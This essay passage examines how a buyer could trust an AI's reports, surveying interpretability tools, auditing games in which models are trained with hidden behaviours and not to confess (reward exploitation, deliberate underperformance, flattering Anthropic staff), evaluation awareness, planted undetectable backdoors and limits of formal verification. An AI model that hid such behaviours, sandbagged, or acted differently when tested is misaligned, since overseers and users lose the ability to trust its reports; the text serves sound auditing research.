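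A newer approach describes activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation, and the second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. It doesn't require them to be true, but the researchers find that they become more informative as training goes on.

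The reconstructions capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions contain some invented details. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may include a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour by repeating the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They edited a description to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit, turned it back into activations, and pushed the model in that direction. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

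The method has helped to explain odd behaviour in real models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

The same tool could help a buyer who suspects the model recognises her tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was in an evaluation even when it didn't say so. These signs were more common in tests than in real conversations, and less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The researchers could not check the result directly, since nobody can observe what the model believes.

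An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles match or exceed the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can express. If an oracle reports nothing, the buyer therefore shouldn't take that as evidence that there is nothing to find, especially if the seller supplied the oracle.

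She can benefit from a description without trusting it. If one mentioned the dealer's watermark, she could add the watermark to her own photographs of unsound machines and run the model on them. If the model always reports "sound" when the watermark is present, a few trials would reveal it.

### Auditors in search of a planted behaviour

Researchers measure how well these methods work with auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games with human teams. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how people rewarded it, and three of the four teams found this out. In the other game, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

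Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat the same audit, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They gave each of 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent made 16 attempts to identify the behaviour for each model and set of tools. In each attempt, it could chat with the model and use at most one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

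| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that force the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Tools that do examine them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence or wasted time on false leads. Models that had been shifted towards honesty, for example, often confessed to faults they didn't have.

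The weights may still have helped the agent in another way. Someone who runs a model herself can make it continue raw text or write the user's lines, while a hosted service may allow only ordinary chat.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles the watermark rule. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely noticed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. This may be because several of those tools analysed the model's response to 50 generic prompts, which were unlikely to trigger the behaviour. But when the agent made one version of the model write the user's side of the chat, the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

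A clean audit therefore gives only modest reassurance. Suppose one seller in ten hides a slant in its model, and an audit finds a hidden slant 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden slant falls from 10% to 4.5%. With the 22% success rate that tools averaged on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. In practice, false alarms would be common, since the agent was allowed nine wrong guesses for every right one.

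These rates may underestimate what is possible now. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may get more out of the same tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) reports better results with a method that retrains a limited part of the model. It first screened 13 AuditBench models for those in which the right prompts brought out the hidden behaviour more than half the time, and much more often than in an ordinary model. Only seven passed, and the method worked on all seven. The screening makes the test cleaner but also easier, because it excludes fainter slants that might still matter to a buyer.

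It is also uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers implant these behaviours with narrow additional training, and that a tool's success may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find.

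### Political facts missing from public weights

Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content, and many Chinese open-weight models avoid or distort certain facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses these models, which were not designed as a test, to study how to extract knowledge that a model conceals.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They distinguished hard censorship, such as a refusal or an error message, from soft censorship, in which the model answers but omits or plays down something important. They found some censorship in all three groups of models, mostly adapted to the provider's home audience, and found that both forms rarely appeared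 together in the same model.

Soft censorship is closer to the seller photographing only four of the seven components. A reader can see a refusal, but she can't tell that an answer omits a fact unless she already knows it.

Public weights have helped researchers find where a model's slant comes from. If a model avoids a subject on its developer's website, either the weights or a filter around them could be responsible, and running a downloaded copy removes the filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research that compared hosted and downloaded versions of Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 showed signs of censorship in several languages, as did other models trained on its outputs, which suggests that training is at least partly responsible. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) also distinguishes censorship by the provider from refusal by the model. It tested 19 models on 50 factual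 claims critical of China's government, and ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic.

Downloaded weights also let a user measure the probabilities a model assigns to statements, as well as read the text it generates. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to true and false statements on eight sensitive topics. After the neutral heading "Tiananmen Square events", a model with 8 billion weights assigned a much higher probability to the true statement that the government sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989 than to a false one. After "Tiananmen Square legacy", it favored a false statement by a similar margin over the true one that China censors discussion of the massacre. A buyer who had tested only the first heading would have thought the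 model reliable on the subject.

In all these studies, researchers detected the slant by asking questions, and they knew which topics to ask about because the censorship was publicly known. The buyer has no such list of topics for the seller's machines.

### What no inspection can rule out

Better tools will not remove some limits on reading weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer of certain kinds of model can plant behaviours that nobody can feasibly detect, even with full access to the weights and the training data.

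A common reply is that worst-case results need not describe typical models. Verification supports this, since it is NP-complete, yet tools answer most of the competition's questions within minutes. The political slant in Chinese models was not hard to find either. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes a similar view of hidden behaviours caused by tampered training data, as its title indicates.

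The reply is convincing when the model comes from a developer with no stake in the sale, because the model's faults are then probably accidental. It is weaker when the seller trains the model, because the seller can deliberately look for the worst case and has a strong motive to do so. If buyers measured q as 0.2 and trusted the result, but the model called every machine "sound" whenever it saw the seller's own photographs, the seller would sell all its machines instead of 44 in 100. Buyers who suspected this and couldn't check would decline to buy, even if the seller was honest.

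The theorem rules out a feasible method that catches every planted behaviour in every model, but it leaves open proofs about particular models, including large ones. No known principle prevents someone from proving a useful limit on q for a full-sized language model; the existing methods are just too weak. They are improving quickly. Some questions about the collision-avoidance networks that originally took days to answer now take seconds. However, the buyer could not use even better tools to find out which photographs the seller shows the model.

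As with source code, the buyer can decline whenever her verifier gives no answer, so an honest seller has a reason to train a network that is easy to verify. At present, such training reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained specifically for provable reliability. One classified 84% of the test images correctly, but for only 66% could a verifier prove that small changes to the image would not alter the correct answer. For another, trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

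## Can a reporting system be built so that publishing it does commit it?

The buyer can act on a report without knowing the whole reporting policy. If the AI passes every sound machine, she needs only a guarantee that it passes at most 3/7 of the unsound ones. A seller could therefore design its system to make that limit easy to check, instead of publishing a large model and leaving her to work out what it does.

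### A ceiling instead of a policy

Let s be the chance that a sound machine gets the report "sound", and q the chance that an unsound one does. Bayes' rule then gives

odds that the machine is sound after "sound" = (0.3 / 0.7) · (s / q)

The fraction s/q is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a message appears in two states. The buyer needs odds of at least 1, so the ratio must be at least 7/3. If the AI wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound machines, the highest acceptable q falls from 3/7 to 0.39.

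The same approach works with more states and actions. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, start from a standard result that a sender loses nothing by using only messages that recommend an action. The receiver then has to know only that each recommendation is worth following. If u is her payoff, this means that for a recommended action a and every alternative b,

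Σ_ω p(ω) · π(a|ω) · [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0

For the recommendation to buy, this comes to 0.3s − 0.7q ≥ 0. Many policies satisfy it, and she doesn't need to know which one the seller uses.

A seller that can choose any q up to a ceiling will choose the ceiling, because each false report of "sound" brings another sale. The buyer should therefore treat the ceiling as the actual rate. With a guaranteed ceiling of 3/7, the seller sells 60 of every 100 machines, as many as if it had published its exact policy.

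In *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, Cheng (2020) proves that a sender cannot gain from vagueness if both sides judge by the worst case and the receiver keeps to a plan made in advance. In Cheng's example, a politician wants a voter to prefer the status quo to a new policy, and can achieve this three times in four with an exact reporting policy. Suppose the politician instead promises to reveal the state in one of two messages, without specifying which message stands for which state. A voter who assumes the worst after each message will always choose the status quo, but a voter who plans ahead will notice that always choosing the new policy has a better worst case.

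Cheng and colleagues allow for less extreme caution. They find that vagueness can help the sender, and sometimes the receiver too, but never when the receiver has only two actions. Both papers assume that the sender doesn't control which policy in the announced set produces the message, but the seller of the machine does, so the buyer has another reason to assume the ceiling.

A ceiling reduces the seller's sales if the provable figure is higher than the true rate. Suppose an inspector can prove only a ceiling of twice the true q, and buyers rely on that ceiling alone. If the seller kept q at 3/7, the provable ceiling would be 6/7 and nobody would buy. The seller therefore has to lower q to 3/14, and it sells 45 machines in 100 instead of 60. Buyers decide correctly for 85 in 100 instead of 70.

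### A short list of messages

A ceiling on false "sound" reports is of little use if the AI can write "no serious defects visible" instead. A few lines of public code can prevent this by discarding every token except "sound" and "unsound" before the program draws one. The buyer then knows every message she could receive, and with two states, two numbers, s and q, describe the policy. She still doesn't know their values, but Probine and colleagues found that a shorter list of possible messages makes them easier to learn.

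Two messages are enough for a buyer with two actions, but when receivers have more choices, a short list of messages can leave out useful information. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, prove that giving a sender with k messages one more adds at most 2/(k − 1) times what the sender can already achieve. Suppose a mechanic wants to tell an owner which of ten equally likely faults a machine has, and each fault needs a different repair. With five messages, the owner makes the right repair half the time. A sixth raises this to 60%, a gain of one fifth, which is below the theorem's limit of one half. With 101 messages, another could add at most 2%.

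A limit on each report may not limit a batch of reports. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, study a noisy channel with a fixed number of messages. A sender facing many independent copies of the same problem can do better by choosing its messages for all of them jointly. But if a seller did this for 100 machines, the buyer of one machine would need to know the rule for all 100. The public code should handle one machine at a time to keep each word's meaning simple.

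### A network that only measures

The seller could also take the choice of words away from the network. Suppose the network scores a machine's wear from 0 to 10, and public code turns the score into a report:

```
if the score is below 4: report "sound"
otherwise: report "unsound"
```

Suppose also that true wear is spread evenly from 0 to 4 among sound machines and from 4 to 10 among unsound ones. If the scores are exact, this rule amounts to full disclosure, and the seller sells 30 of every 100 machines.

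The seller can openly do better by raising the cutoff to 6.57. The rule then passes every sound machine and 3/7 of the unsound ones, so the seller sells 60 without a random draw. The code must hide the score from the buyer, because she would decline any machine she knew had scored 4 or more.

The network's errors limit what either rule guarantees. Suppose the cutoff is again 4 and the network's score for any machine can be off by up to a certain number of points in either direction. The table shows the worst case for the buyer, in which the network scores borderline sound machines too high and borderline unsound ones too low.

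| Largest misreading | Unsound machines called "sound", at most | Sound machines called "sound", at least | Buyer's posterior after "sound", at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 points | 8% | 88% | 0.82 |
| 1 point | 17% | 75% | 0.66 |
| 1.5 points | 25% | 63% | 0.52 |
| 2 points | 33% | 50% | 0.39 |

So the buyer can rely on a gauge that is never off by more than 1.5 points.

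If the buyer has no such guarantee, her posterior must account for her uncertainty about the network. Suppose she thinks the scores are equally likely to be exact or 3 points too low. If they are too low, half of the unsound machines pass. Her average false "sound" rate is then 0.25, her posterior after "sound" is 0.63, and she buys. However, this calculation assumes the error is accidental. A seller that trained the network could have made it score every machine below 4, so that the published rule always reports "sound". If nothing rules this out, the report is cheap talk again, even though she can read the code.

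The advantage of this design is that each machine has a correct wear score. Under the random 3/7 policy, finding an unsound machine with a good report proves nothing. But if a mechanic dismantles a machine that scored 3 and measures its wear at 7, the seller's claim of accuracy to within 1 point is false.

An independent test of the network could supply the missing guarantee, but sellers with bad networks might apply and hope to pass by luck. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) analyses tests of strategic parties and derives an upper limit on the probability that a pass is false. The limit relies on a fee, which keeps out sellers who expect to fail. Suppose an inaccurate network passes 5% of the time, and the fee is a fifth of what the seller gains by passing. A seller that cares only about its average profit will apply only if its chance of passing is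 at least 20%, so one that knows its network is bad stays away. Even if some sellers are unsure about their networks, at most 21% of the networks that pass are inaccurate, whereas all of them could be if the test were free.

#### Scores that carry hidden information

Machine-learning researchers call a similar design a concept bottleneck model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as an encoder that estimates named concepts from the input, followed by a classifier that computes the output from those estimates. In the seller's system, wear is the only concept and the published cutoff replaces the classifier.

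The main problem with these models is leakage, which occurs when an estimate carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that people then can't interpret the estimate as the probability that the concept is present. Even accurate estimates can leak. For example, the seller's network might score a wear of 4.3 as 3.9 whenever the photograph shows the dealer's watermark. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. The paper proposes testing for it by predicting the final answer from the estimates of the concepts that should be least relevant to that answer. If these estimates predict the answer better than the concepts' true values could, they are leaking.

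Another remedy is to pass on less information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that pass on only yes-or-no values, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* finds that some leakage remains. In the seller's system, hidden information can affect the report only by moving a score across the cutoff. If no score is off by more than 0.5, this can change the report for at most 8% of unsound machines. The limit holds even if the seller planted the errors.

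The system also ignores any fault that isn't wear, such as a cracked frame. Some concept-based models let other information bypass the named concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that removing the bypass can make them substantially less accurate. But with a bypass, the seller's network would again control the report in ways the public rule doesn't show. The buyer still depends on the seller for the photographs, and even an exact gauge can't detect wear on a part nobody photographed.

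### Models simple enough to read

A seller could go further and avoid neural networks altogether. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should design models that are interpretable from the start, and that trying to explain black boxes (models whose workings people can't follow) is likely to perpetuate bad practices. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that anyone deploying a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives should first have to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

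A generalised additive model, which is one kind of interpretable model, computes a separate contribution from each variable and adds them up. For the machine described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such a model needs only 20 point values, one for each fact, and a cutoff, so the buyer could read the whole rule. To calculate q, she would still need to know how common each combination of facts is among unsound machines.

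The basic additive model cannot represent cases where the significance of one fact depends on another. Suppose long use is a bad sign in a machine with its original engine but harmless in one with a rebuilt engine. The model can subtract points for a rebuilt engine, but it then subtracts them from lightly used machines too. Adding a term for the combination fixes this but makes the rule longer.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) summarises a dispute among researchers over how much less accurate interpretable models are. Some argue that simplicity itself makes models less accurate. Others reply that this trade-off rarely appears in practice, and that people should prefer transparent models by default.

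The answer depends largely on the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, but additive models remain competitive with them on tabular (spreadsheet-like) data, particularly on small datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network for tabular data that outperformed older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, but matched all the black-box baselines on only two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world tabular datasets and found that models explicitly trained to be sparse, meaning that they use few terms, took significantly longer to train.

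A model's accuracy matters to the buyer only if she has reason to trust the model. Suppose a black box passes 10% of unsound machines and a readable rule passes 20%. If she trusted both, she would decide correctly about 93 of 100 machines with the black box and 86 with the rule. But if she can't tell the black box from a model that always reports "sound", she ignores it and decides correctly about only 70.

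These results mostly concern tabular data, while the seller's evidence is photographs. The photographs have to be turned into facts such as "the seals leak" before an additive model can use them. Using a network for this brings back the measurement errors, and using a mechanic requires the buyer to trust the mechanic.

### Proofs about the reporting code

The two-line wear rule is easy to check by eye, but a real system also contains software that loads photographs, runs the network and delivers the report. When other hosts ran the Kimi models, faults in such software changed the models' output. Formal verification can rule out some of these faults by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof.

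AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce such proofs. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that language models suit the task because the checker rejects any proof with an invented false step, and the model tries again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that, on a mathematical model of a computer, certain test programs exit without crashing on any input under 64 megabytes. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

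Proofs about compiled code help the buyer because they cover the program the computer runs, so she doesn't have to trust the compilation from source code. Reporting code would probably be easier to verify than many of these libraries. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes using Claude Code to build machine-checked versions of more than 30 published algorithms, some far more intricate than a cutoff.

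Larger systems are harder to prove correct. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, finished 27. In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. They then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. A seller could likewise give up some speed for code that is easier to prove correct.

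#### What the proof is about

The buyer also has to read the specification, because proving that a program meets a weak one shows little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a named part of the specification, though a program without such a reference can still have a meaningful specification. In the original method, the verifier was set to assume that the tests would pass, so acceptance showed little about whether the programs gave the right answers.

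Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires the reference, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

Mathematicians have the same difficulty making a formal statement match what they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof language Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and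 choosing the right assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

In the inspection example, the specification has to require "sound" for every score below 4 and "unsound" for every other score. A proof that the program always outputs "sound" or "unsound" would also hold for a program that always outputs "sound". A proof that the program never reports "sound" for a score of 4 or more is better, but still not enough. Suppose the network scores every machine 1 point too low, and the seller would rather keep its good machines. The seller's code could meet this weaker specification by reporting "sound" only for scores between 3 and 4, but every machine that passed would have a true wear between 4 and 5, and so be unsound. Under the full specification,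 with the same faulty network, a buyer's posterior after "sound" would be 0.72.

A random policy requires the further assumption that the draw is fair. The seller's code could draw a whole number from 0 to 6 and pass an unsound machine on 0, 1 or 2. A proof can establish that exactly three of the seven numbers lead to "sound", but not that the seven are equally likely or that the seller didn't keep drawing until it got a 2. A deterministic cutoff such as 6.57 lets the seller make the same sales without this assumption.

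All these proofs hold for any network score from 0 to 10, so they don't show whether the score is accurate. Proving accuracy would require verifying the network itself, which existing tools can do only for small networks and precisely defined sets of inputs. A network that scores wear from one standard photograph could be much smaller than a language model that writes whole reports, so it is a more realistic target for a proof.
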